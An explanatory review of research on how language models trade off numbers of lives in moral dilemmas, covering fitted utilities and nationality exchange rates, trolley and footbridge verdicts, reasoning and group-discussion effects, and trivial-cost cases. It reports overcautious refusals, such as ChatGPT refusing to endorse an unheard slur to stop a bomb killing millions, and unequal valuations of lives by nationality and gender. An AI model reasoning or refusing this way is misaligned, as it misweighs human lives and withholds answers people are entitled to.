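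These shares add up to 100 percent, so the share for numbers can fall just because traits matter more. The shares also depend on the design. The experiment used only the ratios 1:1, 1:2, 1:5 and 1:10, and in the published examples acting never kills more people than it saves. Numbers could have affected the answers more if some cases had favoured inaction. The fall is still good evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B's priorities changed, because the design was the same in both modes.

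All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the weakness with images may not apply to newer ones. The larger Qwen model and Gemini did better, which suggests the weakness is not inherent to models that accept images.

### From pairwise choices to a utility

Mazeika and colleagues studied how much a model values different outcomes, including saving various numbers of lives. They showed it two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. In the conference version, they showed each pair ten times in each order. If a model chose an outcome in 16 of its 20 replies, its preference for that outcome was 80 percent.

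They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would reproduce these percentages. Their model treats the utility of each outcome as slightly random, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it chooses the better one 84 percent of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible. Because comparing every pair would be expensive, the procedure concentrates on pairs whose utilities are close or that involve outcomes it has rarely compared.

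At this stage, every outcome has its own utility, and nothing forces ten lives to rank above nine. Mazeika and colleagues only afterwards fitted a curve to the utilities for each group of people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, a determines how steeply utility rises, and b is the utility of saving one person. The letters mean different things here than in the response curve, where b was the number sensitivity.

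The table shows how much utility increases as more lives are saved, compared with a responder that values every life at 1.

| Lives saved | Utility added on the logarithmic curve | Value added if every life counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.69a | 1 |
| From 1 to 10 | 2.3a | 9 |
| From 10 to 100 | 2.3a | 90 |
| From 100 to 101 | 0.01a | 1 |

Going from 10 to 100 lives adds no more than going from 1 to 10, although it saves ten times as many additional people. The second life adds about 70 times as much as the 101st. People also tend to respond less to each additional life as the numbers grow.

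A responder with this curve can still save the larger group every time, because saving more lives always has a higher utility. Its choices can differ from those of a responder that counts every life equally when there is risk. Suppose it can either save ten people for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of saving 100 people or one. The certain option has a utility of 2.3a + b. The gamble has the same expected utility, because it gives an even chance of 4.6a + b or b, so the responder is indifferent. A responder that counted every life equally would take the gamble, because it saves 50.5 people on average.

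### Exchange rates between groups

Mazeika and colleagues used the curves to calculate exchange rates, meaning how many lives in one group have the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. According to Arctotherium's summary of the results in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the model valued a Nigerian life at roughly 20 times an American one.

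If a model counted each life equally, all of these rates would be one to one. But a large exchange rate may reflect weak sensitivity to numbers as much as a strong preference for one group. When two groups, X and Y, have curves of the same steepness, the number of Y lives equal to one X life is

exp((bₓ − bᵧ) / a)

A rate of ten to one means that changing the group affects utility by 2.3a, the same as going from one life to ten. If a were half as large, so that numbers mattered less, and the effect of changing the group stayed the same, the rate would be 100 to 1, even though the model would favour the group no more than before. If the curves differ in steepness, the rate also changes with the number of lives, so a single figure cannot describe it.

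Equal exchange rates between nationalities would not show that a model gives each additional life equal weight, because it could treat every nationality alike and still give the 101st life almost no weight.

### Whether the logarithmic curve is real

Mazeika and colleagues assumed the curve's form, but they partly tested that assumption. They estimated the utilities without assuming this form, found that the curve often fitted them closely, and dropped the groups for which it fitted badly. Other curves that flatten out might also fit the remaining groups well. The fits they illustrate are for amounts of wellbeing, measured in years of healthy life, rather than for numbers of lives saved.

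Choices show the order of a model's utilities more readily than the distances between them. A model that always prefers more lives to fewer has the same ranking whether its utility is logarithmic or linear in the number of lives. The distances have to be inferred from how consistently it chooses. If a = 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the logarithmic curve predicts that a model will choose ten lives over one 99 percent of the time, five over four 59 percent of the time, and 101 over 100 only 50.4 percent of the time. A model that can compare two numbers would probably choose 101 almost every time, which would contradict the simple version of the curve, where the variance is the same throughout. Direct comparisons of this kind would be a useful test.

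The option labels could also create some of the flattening. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o money or a car, it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, but at $3,000 it chose whichever option was labeled "A". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and found that averaging the two orders made the utilities better at predicting choices. Averaging would also help if the model had a weak preference and a stronger habit of choosing "A". With two similar numbers of lives, that habit would produce an even split, and the fit would give both numbers nearly the same utility, so the model would appear indifferent to the additional lives even if it had a weak preference.

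Evidence about money suggests that how models are questioned can change the shape of the curve. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They described each model's ratings as a power of the amount, where an exponent of 1 means that the rating is proportional to the amount. When nine models rated each amount separately, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. Two of the models also rated all the amounts together, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. Multiplying the amount by ten multiplies the rating by about 1.6 if the exponent is 0.2, and by about 9.5 if it is 0.98.

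When models chose between a gamble and a certain amount of money, their choices were closer to simple arithmetic. Five of the nine models took the gamble in at least 94 percent of the trials in which it offered more money on average. The sums were small, so models may treat lives differently. But the results give reason to doubt that a flattening curve found with one kind of question will predict choices in another. Offering models gambles with lives, like the choice between ten for certain and an even chance of 100 or one, would test the logarithmic curve more directly.

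### Whether the exchange rates depend on the prompt

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with different languages, punctuation, labels and phrasings of the question. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated. This makes it unlikely that the overall ranking came from one wording, but it is weaker support for the exchange rates. Two sets of utilities correlate perfectly even if one is double the other. The correlation can also be high across a varied list of outcomes when the small gaps between similar outcomes change, and exchange rates depend on those gaps.

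The prompt also doesn't say that anyone will die as a result of the choice, as every sacrificial dilemma does. An option might say that ten people in Japan are saved, without mentioning that people in the United States will die as a result. A model could treat the question as asking which piece of news is better, and news about a country also carries information about other things, such as its health care. Its answer might then differ from the one it would give if it had to let one group die to save the other. The rephrasings that Mazeika and colleagues describe, such as asking which option the model would "select", do not remove this ambiguity. The exchange rates are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person.

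### Whether the fitted preferences are coherent

To test whether a model's choices are consistent enough to be described by utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 92.0 percent of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. Larger models were generally more predictable. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but z to x.

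The result for GPT-4o also holds for newer generations of models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Its predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 percent of the time for every model and topic.

However, high accuracy shows only that a model ranks outcomes consistently, not that it ranks them by the number of lives. A model that ranked outcomes by nationality and used the number of lives only to break ties would be as predictable as one that valued every life equally.

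Models' preferences look less coherent in other tests. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, offered models points in a game but attached a consequence, such as shutdown, deletion or free time for the model, to one of the moves. They varied the strength of the consequence from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, 23 showed a statistically significant response to strength, but only five met the researchers' standard for meaningful coherence. This is weak evidence against a coherent response to human lives, because a model may have no stable preference about its own shutdown and still respond consistently to deaths.

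Changing the type of question can also change the implied trade-off. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave six models descriptions of what a user wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel. The values the models gave for single offers often disagreed with the price difference they gave when comparing two offers directly. The models were guessing a user's preferences, but the same check would suit exchange rates between lives, which should not depend on how a researcher asks.

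Stated preferences may also fail to predict behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' task performance by using the models' preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect. It also describes a 2026 study that compared stated preferences with revealed ones, those shown in actual choices, and found that the models had only moderate internal coherence. The same doubt applies to the utilities of Mazeika and colleagues, which come from stated preferences.

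## When saving more people means killing someone

Yang and colleagues pooled two kinds of dilemma, those in which a death is the means of saving other people and those in which it is a side effect. Many philosophers think this difference can matter more than the number of lives, and most recent large models answer as if they agree. With five people at risk, they pull the lever in the switch case and refuse to push in the footbridge case. These refusals show that something besides the numbers affects the models' answers, but they don't show whether the models would push if enough people were at risk.

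### Constraints, means and thresholds

A constraint may rule out all killing, as with Foot's judge, or it may rule out only killing someone as a means. A death is a means if the plan works only because of what happens to the victim, and a side effect if the plan would work as well without the victim there. In the switch case, pulling the lever would still save the five if the side track were empty, so the worker's death is a side effect. On the footbridge, the trolley stops only if it hits the man, so his death is a means.

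The footbridge case also involves physical force, and a responder may object to that rather than to using someone's death as a means. Thomson's loop case helps to separate these two features. The side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley would still reach them if the one person's body didn't stop it. That person's death is a means of saving the others, although nobody pushes anyone.

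Defenders of the distinction argue that pushing the man off the footbridge uses him to save the five, while diverting the trolley kills the worker on the side track without using him. Critics answer that both men lose their lives, so it is unclear why a man's usefulness to the five should decide whether someone may kill him.

Constraints belong to deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. On absolute versions, a constraint applies however many lives are at stake, while on threshold versions it stops applying once the number is high enough. Threshold deontology avoids the conclusion that we should let a million people die rather than kill one. However, it requires a specific threshold, and it is hard to explain why 1,000 lives would be enough if 999 were not.

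The table shows what each view predicts on the footbridge as the number of people saved rises. The two thresholds are invented.

| View | 5 saved | 100 saved | 10,000 saved | 1,000,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of deaths matters | Push | Push | Push | Push |
| Absolute constraint | Don't push | Don't push | Don't push | Don't push |
| Threshold of 1,000 lives | Don't push | Don't push | Push | Push |
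| Threshold of 100,000 lives | Don't push | Don't push | Don't push | Push |

In the switch case, a constraint that covers only killing as a means permits pulling the lever in every column. A constraint against all killing would give the same answers in the switch case as in the footbridge case.

A threshold can also be gradual, so the choice of an exact number matters less. The response-curve formula describes this case well. With an action bias of −6 and a number sensitivity of 1, a responder would push 1 percent of the time to save five people, 20 percent of the time to save 100 and 96 percent of the time to save 10,000.

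### Verdicts at five against one

The usual pair of answers is older than today's chatbots. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, questioned Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021 after training it on 1.7 million examples of human moral judgements. Delphi called pulling the switch "ok" and pushing the man "not ok". It also judged the sacrifice wrong in eight other stories in which one person suffers for the good of the rest. These verdicts are weak evidence of a constraint, because Delphi also condemned 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

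Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put both cases to newer models and pressed them to choose if they hesitated. Seven of the eight chose to pull the lever, and Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to answer. On the footbridge, six refused to push: GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose to push, on the grounds that the numbers were the same, and Mistral again declined to answer.

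Neuman and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce the importance people attach to intention and physical force. The two cases differ in both, so they can't show which one matters. The models may also have repeated a standard answer, as the researchers acknowledge.

The loop case gives a better idea of what the models object to. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) included it among 100 scenarios given to five models available in April 2026. Each model answered three times with its reasoning mode off, or at the lowest setting for Gemini. The table gives the majority verdict on whether the sacrifice was permissible.

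| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Claude's and GPT-5.5's answers fit a constraint against killing someone as a means, but DeepSeek's and Qwen's don't. Both DeepSeek's and Qwen's answers included the objection that pushing the stranger would treat him merely as a means, but diverting the trolley onto the loop would treat the person there the same way. Their answers therefore fit a narrower objection to pushing someone to his death.

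Gemini probably didn't judge by the number of deaths alone, although its other answers are consistent with that. The scenarios also included a transplant case, a type of dilemma in which a surgeon can save several patients by killing one person for his organs. All five models gave the same verdict on it. Madur doesn't report which, but Claude and GPT-5.5 are unlikely to have approved, since they rejected the killing in the footbridge case. Gemini therefore probably objected to the transplant killing too.

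Smaller models also seem to distinguish pushing from other ways of using someone. In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues told three open models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer as people of various ages, genders and nationalities. They reported each model's rate of acting as a difference from a human rate, so adding the human rate to that difference gives the model's own rate. With American personas, the rates were as follows.

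| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 95% | 96% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 99% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 91% | 27% |

Making the death a means did not reduce how often these models acted, but adding a push reduced it sharply. The models were far from consistent, though. With Brazilian personas and prompts in Portuguese, Qwen acted in about 21 percent of switch cases and 84 percent of loop cases, a difference that none of the views above predicts.

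### Whether reasoning makes models more willing to push

Some psychologists have argued that people give more utilitarian verdicts when they deliberate. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, looked for a similar effect in reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They compared OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which is not one. o1-mini pulled the lever in 99.2 percent of replies and pushed the man in 40.1 percent. GPT-4o pulled the lever in 41.5 percent and never pushed the man. Pfeffer and colleagues saw this as clear evidence of a systematic shift, and asked whether more capable models would become more utilitarian in general.

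Their prompt named each dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or the equivalent, and always listed "Yes" before "No". *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models, sending each prompt 1,000 times. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so the study used its closest successor, o3-mini. The table shows the footbridge results from both studies, in replies per 1,000. The last column leaves out every reply that was not a clear yes or no.

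| Model and study | Push | Don't push | No clear answer | Refusal | Push, as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 0 | 890 | 92 | 18 | 0% |
| o1-mini, 2025 | 401 | 194 | 74 | 331 | 67% |
| GPT-4o, 2026 | 1 | 961 | 32 | 6 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, 2026 | 77 | 923 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| o3-mini, 2026 | 34 | 81 | 0 | 885 | 30% |
| o3, 2026 | 102 | 371 | 3 | 524 | 22% |

The result was much weaker in the replication. Both reasoning models still chose to push more often than GPT-4o, but they most often refused to answer, and they said no more often than yes. The weaker result may reflect the change of models as much as any error in the original study, since only GPT-4o appears in both.

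Himmelreich followed the earlier study in separating flat refusals from replies that discussed the dilemma without choosing. Many of GPT-4o's replies were hard to classify because they opened with an apology and then discussed the case. In the trolley problem, it said yes 303 times and no 207 times, gave no clear answer 353 times, and refused 137 times. A stricter rule that counted any reply with refusal wording as a refusal changed the last two figures to 54 and 436 but did not affect the yes and no counts.

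Leaving out all 490 of these replies changes the result more. GPT-4o pulled the lever in 30 percent of all its replies but in 59 percent of its clear answers. In the 2025 study, the figures were about 42 and 57 percent. The two studies differ by 11 percentage points on the first measure but by only 2 on the second, so most of the difference comes from how often the model gave a clear answer.

Something similar happened nine days later, when Himmelreich sent the same trolley prompt to the same version of GPT-4o another 100 times. Yes answers fell from 30 to 14 percent of replies, while refusals and other replies without a clear answer rose from 49 to 69 percent. Among clear answers, the yes share fell from 59 to 45 percent, but the second run had only 31 clear answers, so this drop could be due to chance.

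In the footbridge dilemma, leaving out refusals helps the original claim, because it raises o3-mini's rate of pushing from 3 to 30 percent. But the 30 percent figure is based on the 115 of 1,000 replies that weren't refusals, and the model might have chosen differently in the cases it refused.

Himmelreich got more answers by changing the prompt. Each model replied 100 times to each of three alternative versions. One reversed the order of "Yes" and "No", another described the scene in full, and the third asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of replies that endorsed pushing, with any refusals in brackets.

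| Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Scene described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

When the prompt described the scene, o3-mini stopped refusing and mostly chose to push, and o3 chose pushing more often than not pushing. The original prompt had obscured this difference from GPT-4o, which never endorsed pushing in any version. But the difference depends on the question, since o3 approved of pushing in only 9 percent of replies when asked what was permissible, far fewer than GPT-4o mini.

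GPT-4o mini's answers should be interpreted cautiously because the model may tend to say yes regardless of the question. In one version of the trolley problem, "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, and the model still said yes 91 times out of 100. Himmelreich uses its near-perfect rate of pulling the lever as evidence that models can give utilitarian answers without reasoning, but that argument is weak if the rate reflects a tendency to say yes.

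GPT-4o is a better counterexample. It isn't a reasoning model, but it favoured the sacrifice almost every time in the switch case. It pulled the lever in all 100 replies when the prompt described the scene, and called pulling it permissible in 99.

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low rate on the original trolley prompt to the words "Should I" triggering safety refusals. Two results don't fit this explanation. The version that described the scene also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o never refused it. When another version asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o gave a clear answer 97 times out of 100, and 59 of those answers were no. Refusals explain part of the low rate, but the model's verdicts also changed with the wording.

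None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because o3 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. Madur tested this better by turning reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, Claude and Gemini each changed their majority verdict in one of the 100 scenarios. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek changed theirs in six and eight, and Qwen in nine of 99. All five models still approved of pulling the lever in the switch case.

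Madur does not list the footbridge verdicts with reasoning on, but other results indicate two of them. Claude changed only one verdict, which must have been in a set of paraphrased scenarios, where its consistency fell from ten pairs out of ten to nine. Gemini also changed only one, almost certainly in a different trolley case, where it disagreed with the other four models. So Claude still rejected pushing, and Gemini almost certainly still approved of it.

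Claude's result is weak evidence about long deliberation, because Claude used an average of only 33 tokens (words or parts of words) to reason, compared with Qwen's 2,639. Across the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed on the first attempt, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Some of that rise may be chance, because a second attempt at those scenarios would probably have produced more agreement even without reasoning. Madur also notes that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

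The evidence supports a narrow version of the original claim: two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025 were more willing to push than GPT-4o under some wordings. It does not show that reasoning caused the difference, or that newer models become more utilitarian when they reason.

### What changes when models discuss a dilemma

Several copies of a model discussing a dilemma may reach a different verdict from one copy alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested this with GPT-4.1 and five open models. Alone, a model wrote an argument and rated how acceptable the sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 7. In groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with consensus as the goal, and then each copy gave a private rating.

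Discussion made the models more accepting of the sacrifice in personal dilemmas, in which someone harms a person directly, for example by pushing them. It made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, in which someone might flip a switch instead. In personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8 (0.59 in log odds). If a model working alone rated the sacrifice above the midpoint 20 percent of the time, it would do so about 31 percent of the time after discussion.

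All six models shifted in this direction. The shift ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3. An effect as large as Gemma's would raise the same 20 percent to about 57 percent. When answering alone, the models tended to disapprove, with average ratings from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, all below the scale's midpoint of 4.

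Human groups also become more accepting of such sacrifices. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, a recent study traced this shift in people to greater sensitivity to outcomes. They used the CNI questionnaire to look for the cause in models. By varying whether acting leads to the better outcome and whether a moral norm permits acting, the questionnaire aims to separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a preference for inaction.

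When the researchers pooled the models, ratings rose significantly only where acting both produced the better outcome and respected the norm. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to outcomes, as in people. But greater respect for norms or a weaker preference for inaction could also have raised ratings in these cases. Pooled ratings did not rise significantly in cases like the footbridge, where acting saves more people but breaks a norm. The questionnaire results therefore don't explain why discussion made the models more accepting of personal harm.

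In their abstract, Keshmirian and colleagues instead attribute the shift to weaker sensitivity to norms in some models and greater impartiality in others, and contrast this with human groups. The evidence on impartiality comes from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures impartial concern for everyone's welfare separately from willingness to harm some people for the sake of others. According to the text, groups scored higher on impartiality. But in the results for individual models, impartiality fell in five of the six and acceptance of harm rose in five of the six. If those signs were reported the wrong way round, impartiality did rise, but acceptance of harm mostly fell. The cause is uncertain in either case.

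The extra time for argument may also matter more than the presence of other participants. A single model wrote one argument, while a group had six rounds of discussion. A fairer comparison would let a single model reconsider its answer six times. One published discussion concerns a parent who must hand over one of two children for fatal experiments or lose both. The ratings rose from 2 to 6 as two copies of a model kept agreeing that the parent's duress and good intentions called for empathy. The number of lives at stake stayed the same, and the study did not test whether groups respond more strongly when that number changes.

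### Whether the refusals have a threshold

All the footbridge cases above have five people on the track. Refusing to kill one person to save five is consistent with an absolute constraint against killing, but also with a threshold of 1,000 or 100,000 lives. More replies to cases with the same numbers would not distinguish these possibilities.

GPT-4o illustrates the problem. It endorsed pushing once in 1,000 replies to the original prompt, which corresponds to log odds of about −6.9. In the response-curve formula, the log odds have to rise to zero before a responder pushes half the time. The number of lives needed for this depends on number sensitivity, b:

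lives needed = 5 × exp(6.9 / b)

If b is 2, GPT-4o would push half the time when doing so would save about 160 people. That number rises to about 5,000 if b is 1, and to about 900,000 if b is 0.57, the value that fits LLaMA's text answers in the study by Yang and colleagues. If b is zero, no number would be enough. All four values of b predict the same answer when five people are at risk.

Yang and colleagues raised the ratio to ten to one, but their curves average together cases of killing as a means and killing as a side effect. Fraser and colleagues used a larger number when they asked Delphi about torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Delphi called it wrong, so if it had a threshold for this act, the threshold was higher than hundreds of lives. However, the question was about torture rather than killing, and the word "torture" alone may have produced the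 verdict.

A direct test would give a model the footbridge case with 5, 50, 500 and so on up to a million people at risk, with the rest of the text unchanged. The switch case with the same numbers would serve as a control. If the model became more willing to push as the number rose, researchers could estimate its threshold for pushing. If it still refused to push at a million but pulled the lever in the switch case, its constraint against pushing would be absolute for most practical purposes.

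A million people can't stand on a tram track, so the trolley could instead carry a bomb towards a settlement whose population varies, including a version with only five residents. The researcher would also have to report refusals to answer separately at each number.

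## Trivial benefits and trivial costs set against lives

In most of the dilemmas so far, the people on both sides stood to lose their lives, so a responder only had to decide how much the number of people mattered. When one side stands to lose far less, the responder must also decide whether small harms can add up to something worse than a death. Researchers have tested whether models accept a tiny loss to save a life, and some models refused. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models would let one person die to give a tiny benefit to each of many others.

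### Whether headaches can outweigh a death

Suppose a rescuer has time either to save one person's life or to spare a vast number of other people an hour's headache each. Hardly anyone would let a person die to prevent one headache, but philosophers disagree about whether preventing some larger number of headaches would justify it.

Full aggregation is the view that harms always add up, however small each one is. If a death counts as D units of harm and a headache as h, then N headaches are worse than the death when

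N × h > D

According to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), anyone who simply adds up harms must accept that some number of headaches outweighs a death, as long as a headache counts for anything. If a death is ten million times as bad as a headache, for example, ten million and one headaches outweigh it.

Non-aggregation is the view that harms to different people can't be added together. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism tends toward this view. He holds that an act is permissible if the agent can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) states that a reason to reject a principle must be personal, individual and generic. Because the reasons are individual, a million people with headaches can't combine their complaints into one. Each of them can object only to a headache, and the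 person who would die has a much stronger objection. A strict version of non-aggregation implies, as Taurek argued, that there is no reason to save five people rather than one, so some of its defenders let numbers break ties.

Limited aggregation allows harms to be added up only when each is serious enough to compare with the harm on the other side. Enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. The table shows whom the rescuer should help on each view if the alternative is to save one person's life.

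| The alternative to saving one life | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation | Non-aggregation, with numbers as a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save five other lives | The five | The five | The five |
| Prevent 1,000 cases of paralysis | The 1,000 | The 1,000 | The one |
| Prevent a vast number of headaches | The many | The one | The one |
| Prevent one headache | The one | The one | The one |

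The bottom row is a trivial-cost case, in which someone can save a life by giving up very little. The views agree there because nothing needs adding up, and every plausible moral theory recommends saving the life. If a model gets such a case wrong, the cause must be something other than a rival theory of aggregation. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model is counting, because it might prevent any death, whether one person or a million would die.

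### The slur and the bomb

The best-known failure in a trivial-cost case dates from February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning' that an AI chatbot won’t utter racist slurs* (Villarreal, 2023) reported that the journalist Aaron Sibarium asked ChatGPT whether it was morally acceptable to say a racial slur to stop an atomic bomb from going off, and ChatGPT replied that it was never acceptable.

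The prompt that spread online ruled out every alternative to saying a slur. As Goforth describes it in the Daily Dot article *People are mad ChatGPT isn’t falling for their absurd hypotheticals*, millions of people will die unless a bomb is disarmed, and saying the slur is the only way to disarm it. The speaker is alone, so nobody will hear the slur, and there is no way to evacuate the area or alert the authorities. ChatGPT called the decision difficult but concluded that saying the slur would be wrong, and the Daily Dot got a similar answer in its own test. One reply recommended looking for another way to disarm the bomb "even if it seems unlikely to succeed", although the prompt had ruled this out. National Review's *Why You Can’t Make ChatBotAI Say Racial Slurs, No Matter What* reports that people also asked about a case in which Vladimir Putin would withdraw from Ukraine if someone said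 a slur, and the chatbot gave the same answer.

Most of this evidence is screenshots that people chose to share, but enough people got the same answer to suggest a real tendency. Vice's *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word* objected that no computer will ever be in a position to stop a nuclear war by saying a slur. That is a good reason not to worry about the scenario, but it doesn't explain ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI had worked to keep ChatGPT from producing racist language, and the model may have learned to condemn slurs whatever else the sentence contained. A ban on writing slurs would not have required this answer, because ChatGPT could have approved of saying the slur without writing it.

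Later models seem to do better when the question is put differently. In an online discussion of the episode, a user asked Anthropic's Claude to rank four events by total harm. Claude correctly put the deaths of a family of five first, followed by one death, a slur that one person hears and a slur that nobody hears. But ranking harms is a different task from deciding whether to approve an act, and a model can do well at only one of them.

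### Lesser harms that GPT-4 rejected

GPT-4 showed this split. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked it whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Over 50 replies per act, its answers averaged 3.61 for sacrificing one person and 3.34 for harassing a man, but it answered 1 every time for harassing a woman. In a pilot, it also strongly disagreed with misgendering someone to prevent the apocalypse, which is close to the slur case.

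The researchers asked GPT-4 directly to rank the acts 20 times. In 18 of the rankings, sacrificing a person was the worst, while harassment was the least serious. These rankings conflict with the model's ratings of the dilemmas.

Harassing someone could hardly prevent a nuclear war, so GPT-4 may not have responded to these prompts as if their premise were true. Fulgu and Capraro therefore wrote a fuller story, in which a bomb will destroy a city unless an expert obtains a code from one particular person's stress markers, and getting the markers requires kidnapping and violence. They varied only the names and genders of the expert and the victim. They report the highest and lowest average ratings and the differences between conditions, from which the other two averages in the table were calculated.

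| Expert | Victim is Adam | Victim is Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda | 6.40 | 3.10 |

Changing a few words about the people involved moves the rating across most of the scale, and numbers can't explain the shift because the lives at stake are the same in all four versions. Fulgu and Capraro attribute it to fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and suggest that this made GPT-4 especially sensitive to violence against women. Their best evidence is that the victim's gender mattered a great deal for "abuse" but not significantly for "torture", which is less central to debates about gender. They didn't test the model from before fine-tuning, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

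### Bribes, lobsters and five against four

Trolley problems can also set lives against money or animals. In 2025, researchers gave 14 models 27 cases based on the Absurd Trolley Problems. The models had to answer yes (pull the lever) or no and justify the choice. Each model answered every case under ten framings, for a total of 3,780 answers. One framing was neutral, and the others told the model to reason from a position such as utilitarianism, deontology, fairness, family loyalty or obedience to the law.

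On average, the models pulled the lever in 66 percent of cases under the neutral framing, 82 percent under utilitarianism and 31 percent under family loyalty. These averages are a poor measure of how much the models valued lives, because pulling the lever has different consequences in each case. In one, it saves five people but costs you your life savings. In another, a rich man on the track offers you $500,000 to divert the trolley so that it kills someone else.

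The models almost never took this bribe under most framings, but took it 75 percent of the time under the family loyalty framing. The published results for the utilitarian framing conflict, with 0 percent in one passage and 41 percent in another. Taking the bribe doesn't require valuing money above a life, since one person dies either way. A utilitarian could argue for taking the money and using it to save other people.

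In another case, pulling the lever saves five lobsters and kills a cat. The models pulled it 41 percent of the time under the neutral framing, 81 percent under fairness and 29 percent under utilitarianism. A utilitarian who thinks a cat can suffer or enjoy life much more than a lobster has a good reason to save the cat, so the case can't distinguish a model that ignores numbers from one that counts the lobsters but gives each a low weight. The percentages are also questionable, because with one answer from each of 14 models, the nearest possible values to 41 percent are 36 and 43 percent.

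The game also includes two cases that differ only in their numbers. Of millions of human votes, 73 percent were for pulling the lever at five against one, and 68 percent at five against four. Support fell by only five points, although the net number of lives saved fell from four to one. Fitting the response-curve formula to these two results gives a number sensitivity of 0.17 and an action bias of 0.72. With those values, 67 percent of people would pull the lever even at one against one.

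That prediction is doubtful because both cases favour pulling. Perhaps 68 percent of voters save the larger group whenever there is one, 27 percent refuse to sacrifice anyone, and the other 5 percent need a larger gain. The votes would then be the same, even though most voters were choosing by number.

### Paying to avoid killing an animal

In all of these tests, models give a verdict. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) instead had them act in a simulated corn harvest, where sparing an animal usually uses a little fuel. Each of nine models drove two tractors on autopilot and, when something blocked the route, could drive over it, swerve around it or take a long detour. Swerving usually took 2 units of fuel, from a starting supply of 208 in the published example, but about a fifth of the time it took none. Driving over an animal carried no penalty, while hitting a rock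 took 10 units and damaged the tractor. Every model avoided at least 99 percent of the rocks, so they all understood the choices.

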